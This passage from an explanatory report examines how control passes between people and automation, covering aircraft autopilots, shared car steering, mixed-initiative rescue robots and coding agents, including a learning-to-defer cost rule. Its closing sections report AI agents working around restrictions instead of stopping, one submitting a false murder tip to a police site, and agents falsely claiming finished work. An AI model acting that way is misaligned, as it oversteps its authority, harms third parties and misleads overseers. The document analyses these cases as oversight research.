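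HAVEit's designers considered this kind of control surplus mainly an annoyance. At Nagoya, however, human and machine had opposite goals, and each responded to the other with stronger control inputs.

A machine can also do something its operator did not intend without any struggle for control between them. Before an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in France, its pilots had intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. According to Inagaki, the autopilot had instead received a command to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. At an approach speed of 140 knots, the intended angle would have meant descending at only about 800 feet per minute. No rule about final authority could have prevented this, since the autopilot was following the pilots' command and they did not notice the error.

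Responsibility becomes harder to assign when a machine can overrule people, because the law has traditionally held drivers responsible for their vehicles. Inagaki and Sheridan quote the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". They conclude that automatic intervention would not be permissible if this requirement meant that the human must always be in control.

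The engineer Amy Pritchett raises a related objection in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, warning against systems in which the automation acts freely while a human remains responsible for the outcome. The human then has to detect subtle problems and take over instantly, though people are poor monitors. Final authority would not solve this problem, because the human may have no realistic chance to use it.

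That is also the best argument against making human authority absolute. Inagaki cites the engineer William Rouse, who observed that people most need help when they have the least attention to spare to ask for it. Anyone with time to instruct and supervise an automatic aid could probably do the task alone. Inagaki (1995) had made a similar case in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, arguing that it is unwise always to insist on human control, partly because people may distrust a correct warning.

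Laboratory studies give some support to both human and machine initiative. In one study that Inagaki reviews, people managed resources more efficiently when they could decide when to switch on automation for another task. In another, letting the computer decide worked better when the workload could rise abruptly. Tired people were also less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to use it. The case for machine initiative is therefore strongest when events are sudden or the human is tired, and weak when there is time to choose.

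A machine can sometimes correct an action without opposing the person's intention. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 tried to climb away from a mountain near Cali in Colombia, but forgot to retract the speedbrakes they had extended to descend. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. A pilot would have little reason to want maximum thrust and speedbrakes together, so the machine would have had unusually good evidence of what the crew wanted. A car that blocks a lane change has much weaker evidence of what the driver wants, which is a reason to prefer soft protection there.

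### Steering together instead of switching

Soft protection is a mild form of shared control, whose supporters hope to avoid abrupt switches, and with them some of the disputes about who may overrule whom. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, describe a common way to combine the two inputs:

u_s = λ · u_h + (1 − λ) · u_c

Here u_h is what the driver does, u_c is what the automation does and u_s is what the car receives. The driver has complete control when λ is 1, and the automation does when λ is 0. A designer can fix λ or let it vary with the situation.

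Mixing the inputs in this way limits the driver's authority, even if nobody calls it overruling. If λ is 0.5 and the automation is steering straight ahead, a driver who wants the wheels to turn by 10 degrees has to command 20. In haptic shared control, by contrast, a motor applies force to the steering wheel itself, so the driver can feel which way the automation is steering and resist it. Whether the driver can overpower the motor depends on how strong the designers have made it.

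*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared haptic shared control with traded control in a driving simulator. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road while the car held a constant 50 km/h. On every automated drive, the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash.

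In the shared mode, the driver and the automation could both turn the wheel at any time. In the traded mode, a light force on the wheel switched the automation off. It gradually regained control once the driver had applied less than that force for more than a second. Each person drove four times in each mode.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Time to respond to the failure | Shorter by 1.33 standard deviations |
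| Driver's strongest steering force | Lower by 0.57 standard deviations |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer by 0.35 standard deviations |
| Number of interventions | Higher by 1.37 standard deviations |
| Conflict between the two steering forces | No clear difference |

The biggest differences are the hardest to interpret because the researchers measured responses differently in the two modes. A response began when driver and automation started to push against each other in shared control, but when authority passed to the driver in traded control. They also counted interventions differently, and a driver sharing control can push against the automation many times without taking over. Time to collision had the same definition in both modes, so it is better evidence that shared control was safer, though the difference was modest.

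Drivers also tended to report more control, better cooperation and greater trust with shared control, though George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. They did confirm that drivers felt less understood by the car when the steering forces conflicted more, even though the automation followed a fixed path and could not adapt to any driver. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, drivers who responded later to the failure reported having more control, so feeling in control is an unreliable sign that someone can prevent a crash.

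Sharing control did not remove the problem of responsibility. Participants felt highly responsible in both modes, but they had been told to intervene when the automation behaved unsafely. One felt less responsible under shared control when the forces on the wheel seemed to push them into certain moves.

The comparison favours shared control only for the versions tested. The traded mode had no takeover requests or audible warnings, and George and colleagues say that neither mode represents the state of the art. In every critical event the human was right and the machine was wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether shared control would help a driver who has not noticed a danger that the machine has detected. George and colleagues leave that case to future research.

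*Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021) made shared control part of a requested takeover. Instead of giving the driver full control at once, the car gave equal weight to the driver's inputs and those recorded earlier from an experienced driver. Thirty-two people tried both shared and complete takeovers in a simulator. The vehicle ahead braked hard, either one second after the takeover request or, in the more urgent version, at the same moment.

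With shared control, drivers on average stayed further from a collision in both versions, even though they generally braked later. Zhou and colleagues suggest that drivers may have delayed because the car was helping them. Shared control made the results more consistent when drivers had the extra second, but in the urgent version the results varied more between drivers, and several crashed.

In that version, 26 of the 32 drivers kept a clearly larger margin with shared control, five kept about the same margin and one kept a clearly smaller one. Zhou and colleagues link worse performance to mental overload and recommend training. But the worst group in their comparison is that one driver, who braked sooner than in the complete takeover and reported a much higher workload. One driver is too little evidence to explain why some people do worse with shared control, but the result does show that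 a system can improve the average outcome while making an emergency worse for someone.

### Gradual changes of control

A gradual change of control can be partly mandatory and partly discretionary. Suppose a bend requires the wheels to turn by 3 degrees. An inattentive driver is steering straight ahead and the automation is steering by 4 degrees. With the formula for mixed inputs, the car stays on the road only if

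(1 − λ) × 4 ≥ 3, so λ ≤ 0.25

The driver's share of control has to fall from 1 to 0.25, and that part of the change is mandatory under the ability-based definition. If the system reduces the share further to 0 because the automation follows the lane more smoothly, the rest of the change is discretionary. The division into mandatory and discretionary can still work here, but it has to classify amounts of control instead of whole transitions.

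This calculation simplifies real driving, where the driver may respond to the car's movement and nobody knows in advance exactly how much steering the bend will need. With haptic control, the driver and the automation may have no fixed shares of the steering, since the result depends on how hard each pushes from moment to moment.

The burden-of-proof rule adapts more easily to interventions of varying strength. A gentle nudge on the wheel takes little autonomy from the driver, so a smaller expected gain in safety can justify it than a strong pull would require. Goodrich and Boer already had their system respond more forcefully as the time to lane crossing shrank, and they thought it might be desirable for an intervention to leave the driver some control.

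Identifying who started a gradual change of control can be harder than saying why it was needed. Assigning a transition to one of Lu and colleagues' six types requires knowing who initiated it and who is in control afterwards. When a tired driver's grip slowly relaxes and the automation does more of the steering, neither has clearly started a transition, and both are still steering at the end. To reconstruct a crash, an investigator would need a continuous record of both steering forces and an estimate of where the car would have gone without either one.

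## Remote-controlled robots that can take control from their operators

Rescue teams and nuclear workers send robots into places too dangerous for people and usually drive them by remote control. The operator sees little more than a video feed and a map, and may have to stop driving to brief a colleague. A robot that navigates by itself could keep going in the meantime, but dust or radiation can disturb its sensors.

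*Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) describes a system in which either the operator or the software can change which of them is driving the robot. Robotics researchers call this mixed initiative. Emergency braking and Autoland take control only when something seems badly wrong, whereas this software may take control because the robot is making slow progress. The operator can take control back by pressing a button.

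*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes experiments from 2001 in which Goodrich and three colleagues gave remotely operated robots four control systems with different amounts of autonomy. The more autonomous the robot, the longer its operator could neglect it without seriously harming its performance.

Those experiments compared fixed amounts of autonomy. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) let the operator switch modes during the task. The operator could drive a simulated robot with a joystick (manual mode) or click on a destination and have the robot drive there (autonomous mode). In usable data from 23 participants, operators who could switch outperformed those limited to either mode in various circumstances. Later work let the software switch modes too.

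### How the software decides to switch

The software, called EMICS, compares the robot's progress with that of an ideal robot:

1. A route planner calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. It uses a map without sensor noise or unexpected obstacles.
2. EMICS compares this with the robot's actual speed. The difference is the error, e, which ranges from 0 to 0.1 m/s. The robot can go faster than that, but it cannot change speed by more than 0.1 m/s at once.
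3. EMICS smooths the error so that a brief hesitation counts for little:

   E_t = 0.06 × e_t + 0.94 × E_(t−1)

4. If the smoothed error, E, reaches about 0.07 m/s and the robot is not reversing, EMICS changes to the other mode.
5. It sounds an alarm, announces the new mode and restarts the smoothing, which prevents it from switching again for a couple of seconds.

Reversing is an exception because a driver backing out of a corner makes no progress towards the goal but should not lose control halfway through.

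Chiou and colleagues set the values 0.06 and 0.07 by replaying the 2016 drives and choosing the values that best reproduced the moments when operators had changed mode. They penalised any predicted switch more than five seconds from a real one.

As an illustration, suppose the robot is making perfect progress when the operator looks away and it stops. The error is then 0.1 m/s at every update, and after n updates the smoothed error is

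E_n = 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ)

| Updates since the robot stopped | Smoothed error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.027 m/s |
| 10 | 0.046 m/s |
| 15 | 0.060 m/s |
| 20 | 0.071 m/s |

Assuming ten updates per second, the software would take over after about two seconds. If the operator started driving properly again after one second, the smoothed error would fall and the software would not take over. A robot that was always 0.05 m/s too slow would never trigger a switch, because its smoothed error could not rise above 0.05.

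The rule measures only the performance of whoever is driving and does not estimate how well the other would drive. Chiou and colleagues assume that the new driver can correct the problem.

### Distracted operators and noisy sensors

The first test of EMICS used the same simulated maze as the 2016 experiment and 16 of the same people. In one part of the maze, artificial noise disturbed the robot's laser scanner. In another, the operator had to say whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes were the same object, and was told to put this task ahead of driving.

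Each operator drove once when both they and the software could switch control, and once when only the software could. The researchers compared these drives with ones the same people had made seven months earlier, when only the operator could switch control.

| Average per drive | Operator switches | Both can switch | Software switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
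| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Time for the shapes task | 40.0 s | 34.5 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Changes of mode | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

The differences in collisions were not statistically reliable, but the drives were clearly faster and less demanding when the software could switch. Practice may explain some of this, since everyone had driven the maze before. Chiou and colleagues note that practice at choosing when to switch cannot explain the good results of the software-only drives, because operators did not make that choice in those drives, but operators could still have become better at steering.

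When both the operator and EMICS could switch control, EMICS started an average of only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes. It may have helped mainly by reassuring operators that they could concentrate on the shapes. One operator said that even a completely neglected robot would "do something meaningful".

The software-only drives needed about three changes of mode, while operators who were free to choose the mode made about ten. People who switched often in the earlier drives also tended to switch often when EMICS was available. Many of the operators' transitions were therefore probably discretionary, and reflected preference or habit more than need.

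### Taking control back and forth

The second experiment used a real robot in a university building in Birmingham. Twelve people drove it from room to room in a mock rescue, looking for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that represented victims. A meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. After each room, the operator had to mark the findings and the robot's path on a floor plan. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser scanner, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

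| Average per drive | Manual driving only | Operator switches | Both can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Workload score | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Changes of mode | None | 9.1 | 15.1 |

This time everyone tried all three arrangements in varying order, so practice is less likely to explain the differences. Operator-only switching was reliably faster than manual driving. Times with EMICS fell between the two and did not differ reliably from either, so the advantage seen in the simulator was not repeated.

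Chiou and colleagues blame what they call a conflict for control. An operator might drive up to a hazard sign to read the letters while the route planner's goal was still the centre of the room. EMICS counted the detour as poor progress and switched to autonomous mode. The operator, who had not finished reading, switched back, and the error began to build up again. The pause of a couple of seconds after each switch was too short to prevent this.

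The number of switches fits that account. EMICS made 3.4 switches per drive, and operators made about 11.7, compared with 9.1 when they had sole control. The extra 2.6 could be operators reversing most of the switches EMICS had made. Drives with more switches by EMICS also took longer, which could be because the conflicts wasted time or because EMICS stepped in more often for operators who were already struggling.

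The pilot and the autopilot at Nagoya worked against each other at the same time, whereas here the operator and the software took turns, each with full control until the other took it. In both cases the machine was directed toward a goal that the human did not have at that moment.

Participants generally trusted EMICS but found it intrusive at times, and some thought it redundant because switching control manually was easy. It may be most useful in situations the experiments didn't test, such as a lost radio link or an operator who has collapsed.

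### Comparing both drivers before switching

Later systems use more information to avoid conflicts. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) adds the operator's state and intentions to the switching rule, and reports fewer conflicts and collisions than with EMICS. If the software can infer that the operator is heading for the hazard sign, it need not treat the detour as a failure.

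Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, took a different approach, which is to predict how well each mode would work. Their software divides the route into segments and chooses the mode for each one with

α* = argmax H(F, α)

Here α is the mode (manual or autonomous), F is the set of disturbances in the segment, such as uneven ground or laser noise, and H is the expected "robot health", a score for how well the robot is running. The software looks up the average health for each mode in earlier drives under the same conditions and picks the mode with the higher average.

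Fourteen people used both this system and EMICS in a simulator.

| Average per drive | EMICS | Predictive system |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 170.9 s | 177.8 s |
| Conflicts counted by the experimenter | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Share of time in manual mode | 36% | 45% |
| Response time on a shapes task | 7.9 s | 10.4 s |

Conflicts fell by about two thirds with the predictive system, and nine of the 14 operators preferred it. But operators had to drive more and responded more slowly in the shapes task, and neither driving time nor robot health improved reliably.

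The researchers had also programmed the predictive system with the table entry that applied to each segment, so it did not have to recognise the disturbances itself. The operators and the robot's route planner had no advance information about the disturbances. The predictive system might lack this advantage in a collapsed building.

### Can a machine make a discretionary transition?

Lu and colleagues hold that a transition started by automation can only be mandatory, because software follows built-in rules. Ramesh's system fits this description well, since it always picks the same mode for the same segment and table. Any discretion belonged to the researchers, who decided that the software should maximise robot health rather than, for example, the operator's free time. Calling the software's switch discretionary could obscure that decision and make it harder to hold anyone responsible for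 it.

Machine learning does not clearly refute this argument. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) describes a system that learns when teams of people and robots should change their level of autonomy. Nobody wrote its switching rules by hand, but people still chose the goal of its learning. Lu and colleagues accept that a future machine with something like consciousness might make optional transitions.

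Goodrich and Boer's definition, however, depends on what the situation requires, and their actor can be a machine. Flemisch's definition fits Ramesh's system even more closely, because the software rates one driver's ability above the other's. On a clear stretch of floor, the operator could drive the robot well. If the software takes over there because the table gives autonomous driving a slightly higher score, its rule requires the transition but the situation does not, and the operator could have kept control without harm.

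People follow such rules too. An operator might resolve to hand over control whenever the robot would drive better, and always do so. If that resolution counts as a decision rule, many human transitions are not optional either. If it doesn't, Lu and colleagues need another reason to treat the software differently. They suggest that the software lacks free will, but then the classification of a mode change depends on a philosophical question that no record of the drive could settle.

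Their definition of a mandatory transition also fits mixed initiative poorly, because its rule applies to the actor previously in control. When EMICS takes over, the rule applies to the software instead, and the human who was driving can reverse the change at once.

Goodrich and Boer's approach is more useful for classifying these transitions. If every transition a machine starts is mandatory, the label means only that a machine started it, and emergency braking is in the same category as a switch to a slightly smoother driver. Lu's point still matters when deciding who is responsible for a bad switch, because the people who set the objective made the choice.

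Some of the robots' transitions may still have been mandatory. Suppose that a robot needs a health score of at least 3 (an invented figure) to continue safely, and that autonomous driving would score 3.8. Taking over from the operator is discretionary if manual driving would score 3.4, but mandatory if it would score 2. Ramesh's formula gives the same answer in both cases because it identifies the best mode without testing whether the current one is good enough.

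EMICS has the opposite limitation, because it tests whether progress is good enough but never compares the two drivers. Its switches therefore seem closer to mandatory ones. However, its threshold is based on when people chose to switch, and many of those choices were probably discretionary. Reaching that threshold, 0.07 m/s, may show only that a typical operator would have wanted to switch.

### What the designers have to provide

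HAVEit's cars could start a mandatory transition but only propose a discretionary one. A robot that tested for both could similarly take control when the operator's driving fell below an acceptable level, and only display a suggestion when a transition was discretionary. This would probably have avoided some of the conflicts in Birmingham, but not those in which the software mistook a detour for a failure.

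Any comparison of abilities must therefore use the operator's current goal. It must also cover cases where neither driver can cope. In the first EMICS experiment, the sensor noise and the shapes task came in different parts of the maze, so one driver was always unimpaired. If they had come together, EMICS could have passed control back and forth between a distracted human and a robot with unreliable sensors, although stopping the robot would often be better.

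Repeated switching needs a limit even when the comparison is sound. Ramesh and colleagues warn that their system could change modes in quick succession if the segments were short. One remedy is to require a minimum gain, c, before switching:

H(other mode) − H(current mode) > c

If c is 0.3, an operator who scores 3.7 would keep control even if autonomous driving scored 3.8. The designer could raise c for a while after the operator reverses a switch, since the reversal shows that the operator is paying attention and disagrees. A fixed waiting period is simpler, but it would delay an urgent switch.

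Chiou and colleagues propose negotiation for the remaining disagreements. The operator could refuse to give up control during a manoeuvre, and the software could insist in a critical situation. *Negotiating Control* (2024) outlines a system with a separate module for settling these disputes. However, a refusal needs a time limit because an operator who has collapsed cannot answer.

Some designs mostly avoid the dispute by having the robot ask a person. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a system for teams of exploration robots, a robot can suspend its own mission and wait for a person to choose where to take a measurement. Waiting is reasonable when the robot needs expert judgement and is somewhere safe, but it would not help if the operator had stopped responding.

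Operators also need to know why the software proposes a switch so they can judge whether to refuse it. *Robot Health Indicator* (2023) tested an on-screen bar showing the robot's health. Most participants preferred having the bar, and they drove unhealthy robots manually for longer when they could see it. But the robots spent about as much time in poor health as without it, and the bar seemed to take extra effort to read. People also differed in how much detail they liked in explanations of why the mode should change. Six participants never lowered their ratings as the explanations became more detailed, while two lowered theirs with each increase in detail.

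Explanation matters more as the software improves. The one participant who preferred EMICS to Ramesh's newer system agreed that the newer system was better at switching. But EMICS's "silly mistakes" were easy to spot and correct, and the participant worried that a system with better judgement would make mistakes that were harder to spot.

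## Software agents that stop, ask or are interrupted

A software agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer under a person's supervision. Coding agents read and edit files and run commands, while browsing agents operate websites. Like the rescue robots, these agents can pass control to a person or lose it to one, but they can usually stop without endangering anyone. A car needs a time budget because it keeps moving while the driver responds, whereas a coding agent that asks a question can normally wait overnight for the answer. There are exceptions, such as an agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database. But most handovers take up only the person's time and attention, so designers have much more freedom to choose when they happen.

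### How people supervise agents

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 53% restricted what the agent could access. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that supervision also includes planning the work with the agent and reviewing it afterwards.

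People and agents tend to control different kinds of decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The agent took an average of about ten actions per instruction. When it asks a question, it therefore often hands over one decision while keeping control of the rest of the job.

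In the survey, the autonomy developers gave agents depended more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. The respondents were volunteers, many of them recruited through LinkedIn, so they may not be typical of developers.

### Which handovers are mandatory

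Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed record of why control passes between users and software agents. It divides Claude Code sessions into turns, which begin when the agent starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Claude itself classified the reasons in samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The study does not use the terms "mandatory" and "discretionary"; this report applies them in the last column of the table below, mainly in the sense based on ability.

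| Why control passes | Share | Mandatory or discretionary? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent offers a choice of approaches | 35% of the agent's stops | Usually discretionary |
| The agent needs diagnostic information or test results | 21% of stops | Mandatory if only the person can get them |
| The agent asks about a vague or incomplete request | 13% of stops | Depends on the harm a wrong guess would do |
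| The agent lacks a password or access | 12% of stops | Mandatory |
| The agent asks for approval before acting | 11% of stops | Mandatory if a rule requires approval |
| The person supplies missing context or a correction | 32% of interruptions | Depends on whether the agent could have succeeded without it |
| The agent is slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% of interruptions | Mandatory if it is stuck |
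| The person has had enough help or wants to do the next step | 14% of interruptions | Discretionary |
| The person changes the requirements | 5% of interruptions | Perhaps not a transition at all |

A missing password is the clearest case of a mandatory transition, since the agent cannot continue without it. The agent must also stop if it has the password but the user has forbidden it to log in, because it lacks the authority to continue even though it is able to.

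Requests for clarification are harder to classify because whether an agent has to ask depends on how much harm a wrong guess could do, as well as on how uncertain it is. Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up" a folder of old reports, which could mean renaming them or deleting them. If the agent would rename them, asking first is discretionary, because the user can easily change the names back. If it would permanently delete the only copies, asking is mandatory, even though the agent is no more uncertain.

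The definitions classify approval requests differently, as they do the delivery firm's ban on cruise control in the rain. By default, a rule in Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, so the handover is mandatory under Lu and colleagues' definition. The user can remove the rule in the settings, and the same agent then carries out the same command without a handover.

When a developer corrects an agent, an observer can't easily tell whether the correction was necessary, as with drivers who brake early, because the agent might have noticed its own mistake a minute later. In Wu's survey, 65% of developers said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54% when it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. An agent that has misunderstood the task will probably fail unless someone steps in, while an overcomplicated program may still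 work. With software, a researcher could in principle test whether an interruption was necessary by restoring a saved copy of the session, running it several times without the interruption and counting how often the agent recovers.

Changing the requirements resembles lowering the set speed of adaptive cruise control, which does not count as a transition.

Control also passes to the developer when an agent says it has finished. Wu and colleagues found that 41% of developers often encountered agents that claimed to be done when parts were missing or broken. If the developer believes the claim, nobody is working on those parts, which is what HAVEit's designers called a control deficit. A message that only says the work is complete does not prevent this.

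### How often agents ask and people interrupt

People approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience, but interrupt more often. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. In a session of four turns, and assuming that each interruption is independent of the others, the chance of at least one rises from

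1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% to 1 − 0.91⁴ ≈ 31%

The company interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A new user who checks every action can reject a bad one before it happens, and so has little reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong, which is close to management by exception.

That is plausible, but experience may not be the only cause. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and people who completed 750 sessions probably differed from those who gave up after 20. Wu's survey also gives less reason to think that people who grant agents more freedom compensate with other checks. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often and were no more likely to use other safeguards.

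Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted it more often as complexity rose, but the increase was smaller. With agents that other companies built on Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Checking each action is impractical when a task has hundreds, so on hard tasks people depend more on the agent to raise problems.

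Independent data from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contradict Anthropic's finding that Claude Code asks more often than people interrupt. The dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in 3.0–3.2% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5–5.2%. Users let the agent finish another 46% or so of turns before correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

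The developers in SWE-chat were early adopters working on public projects, so they may have given clearer instructions or watched the agents more closely than the average user would. The two studies may also have counted clarification questions differently. Even so, the SWE-chat figures are a reason not to rely on agents to start most of the necessary handovers. Baumann and colleagues report that agents rarely signalled uncertainty and that users typically found errors only by inspecting the output.

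Asking more often might not help, because people dislike constant interruptions. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred agents to check in at key milestones and another two wanted to hear from them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### A rule for when to ask

Machine-learning researchers have a formal answer to when a machine should hand over a decision, called learning to defer. The machine compares its own expected error with the human's, adding the cost of asking to the human's side. It hands over when

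E_human + c < E_machine

where E is the expected cost of errors and c is the cost of asking.

Suppose a coding agent has to import a customer's file and cannot tell whether 03/04 means 3 April or 4 March. A wrong guess would take 60 minutes to repair. The agent has a 20% chance of guessing wrong, the user has a 2% chance of answering wrong, and a question takes 5 minutes of the user's time.

agent decides: 0.20 × 60 = 12 minutes

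user decides: 0.02 × 60 + 5 = 6.2 minutes

The agent should ask. If it finds other dates in the file that reduce its chance of error to 8%, the expected time lost by carrying on falls to 4.8 minutes, and it should carry on without asking. The expected time lost is the same for both options when the agent's chance of error is 6.2 / 60, or about 10%.

This is a discretionary transition in Goodrich and Boer's sense. Even with a 20% chance of error, the agent's guess would probably be right, and a mistake would be a fixable nuisance. The agent asks because the user would do better, much as the predictive robot system selected whichever driver had the higher score. But the rule alone does not identify mandatory handovers. If the user is asleep and waiting would be equivalent to losing 30 minutes, the agent guesses under this rule. Guessing is sensible for dates in a file, but not if an error would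 destroy the customer's only records. Designers could assign such errors an enormous penalty, or list actions that always require a person.

David Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer in 2018, in a paper on making automated decisions fairer and more accurate. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces part of the approach to work from 2016 that trained a model together with its rule for handing over cases. Such a rule is hard to train directly because each choice is all or nothing, so a slight change to the model usually doesn't change who decides. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed an influential one in 2020.

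Later research has examined whether doing well on the surrogate objective leads to good handovers. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several earlier surrogates could miss a perfect rule even when the model could represent one. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) considers several experts who each charge a fee. The best rule sends each case to the expert with the lowest expected total of error penalty and fee. The paper proves that, for a standard surrogate, the handover decisions approach the best possible ones as training approaches the surrogate's minimum. The proof does not show how much data the training needs or how well the rule works with people whose performance varies from hour to hour.

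### When the estimates are wrong

The rule depends on the agent's estimate of its own chance of error. If the agent puts its chance of misreading the dates at 5% when it is really 20%, it calculates an expected loss of 3 minutes and carries on without asking. The true expected loss is 12 minutes, nearly twice the time lost by asking.

Being right on average is not enough either. Suppose an agent faces 100 decisions like this one, with the same costs for questions and mistakes as before. Eighty are easy, with a 2% chance of error, and 20 are hard, with a 50% chance, so the average chance of error is 11.6%.

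| How the agent rates its chance of error | What it does | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly for each decision | Asks about the 20 hard ones | 220 minutes |
| 11.6% for every decision | Always asks | 620 minutes |
| 2% for every decision | Never asks | 696 minutes |

An agent that knows its average performance exactly but cannot tell hard decisions from easy ones does almost as badly as one that never asks. Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks, which suggests that it can partly make this distinction. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

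The agent's estimate of the user can also be wrong. If the user is new to the subject and has a 15% chance of giving a wrong answer about the dates, asking loses 14 minutes and the agent should decide for itself. Anthropic's study of expertise found that when sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of them without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Some of these users had presumably regained control of a problem they could not solve. But even a novice usually knows better than the agent what they want the program to do.

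Users who could answer an agent's question well may also answer without thinking. In Wu's survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. A command with a 20% chance of being wrong is just as likely to be wrong after a user approves it without reading it. Asking took time without reducing the risk, and the user now appears responsible for the outcome.

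Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

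Too many questions can make this worse, since earlier research on security warnings found that people pay less attention to them with repetition. The human's error then depends partly on how often the machine asks, although it is fixed in the simple rule. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers a related problem, in which language models defer to experts who already have a backlog of other cases. A tenth question in an hour may burden a busy developer much more than the first.

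### Agents that did not stop

An agent can also fail to hand over control when it has no acceptable way to continue. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude models, some on websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and notified the agencies.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic said that most of the reported behaviours were forms of "persistence", in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given. These were cases in which something had gone wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often Claude works around restrictions across all its tasks, or how often agents stop when they should.

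These cases are best understood as mandatory handovers that did not happen. Once the agent could not complete the task within its restrictions, it should have reported the problem and let a person decide whether to lift the restriction, change the task or give up. The definition based on ability fits imperfectly, because an agent that gets around a restriction is evidently still able to continue. It lacks the authority to do so, and Lu and colleagues' definition therefore fits better.

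Here the agent kept control when it should have returned it, and the person may not have known there was a decision to make. On Air France 447, by contrast, the autopilot disconnected when the pilots were not ready to take over.

Such an agent might continue even if it estimated its own error more accurately. If a forbidden route has a 5% chance of failing, the learning-to-defer rule gives it an expected loss of 3 minutes, compared with 6.2 minutes for asking a question, so the agent takes the route. The expected loss includes mistakes in the task but not the breach of a restriction. The agent therefore has to check whether an action is allowed before it compares who would do the job better.

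An agent may need to stop even when it is able to continue. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it in October when Anthropic told them. The agent had everything it needed to complete the form, but it should have stopped before submitting it because inventing evidence in a murder case is unacceptable. It had to recognise this from the content of the page.

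Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. Designers can also require approval before irreversible actions. These seem rare. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of nearly a million by agents built on Claude appeared irreversible, so a person could give each of these much more attention than a stream of routine requests. Similarly, 65% of the developers in Wu's survey wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

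If an agent gets around an approval rule, the person needs another way to find out. Only 20% of the developers in the survey logged or audited their agents' actions. The rest could review the finished code closely and still miss an action that left no trace in it.
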